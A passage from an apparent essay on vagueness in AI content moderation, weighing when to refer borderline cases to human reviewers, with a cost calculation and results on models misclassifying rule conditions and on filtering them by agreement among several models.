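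Susanne Bobzien tries to stop this regress by dividing cases into three groups that stay the same at every level. Bolton argues that her theory gives an implausible account of borderline cases and may be inconsistent. He prefers to describe vagueness by how people behave. When a pile shrinks grain by grain, competent speakers need not agree on when to call it a heap, when to deny that it is one, or when to answer some other way. If he is right, we shouldn't expect people or models to agree on exactly where "borderline" begins.

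Berlin and Swanda ran into the same difficulty in practice. They gave each constitution a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", to tell models what to do in doubtful cases. But models given the same level still resolved some of these cases differently, because the level was vague too.

### When is it worth asking a person?

Vague edges do not make a referral band useless. Suppose a wrong verdict costs a platform 20 times as much as a human review, the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Review then pays for itself whenever the model's chance of error is above 15%:

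$$20 \times (0.15 - 0.10) = 1$$

At 15%, the expected saving equals the cost of the review, so it hardly matters whether the platform refers an item at 14% or 16%. But at the main threshold, a small change in a score can change whether a post stays up. Higher-order vagueness is therefore often a minor problem for a moderator, even though it is a serious one for a theory of vagueness.

The calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that the reviewer is more likely than the model to find it. That is reasonable when the reviewer can look up something the model lacks, such as the rest of a conversation, but less so when both see the same post and policy. For example, when Gemma and Qwen disagreed about a post, Majumdar and colleagues' two reviewers agreed only weakly about which model had made the better decision.

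The platform also has to find the cases worth referring. Rhodes argues that models can't be trusted to do this themselves, because a model won't refer a case if it wrongly classifies the condition as one a fixed check can settle. GPT-4o made this mistake on 71% of the 24 conditions in the credit agent's rules that needed judgment. The sample is small, so the figure is imprecise, but an error rate anywhere near it would defeat the purpose of referral.

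Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to choose texts for human review. Rhodes tried a strict version, which accepted a condition as checkable only if all four models classified it that way. On the regulatory texts, 32 of the 33 accepted conditions were correct. But the method sent the other 198 to a judge, including 121 that a fixed check could have settled. On the credit agent's rules, it accepted 41 conditions, seven of them wrongly, because all four models had made the same mistake. Reviewing only the cases where models disagree will miss errors like these, so it makes sense for people to check a random sample of the unanimous cases too.

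Referring a case to a reviewer who is no more likely than the model to be right can still be worthwhile if the platform keeps the decision. The reviewer can give reasons, take responsibility for the decision and turn it into a new rule or precedent, as Berlin and Swanda do when they add each resolved dispute to the constitution. Later copies of the post then need no further review.
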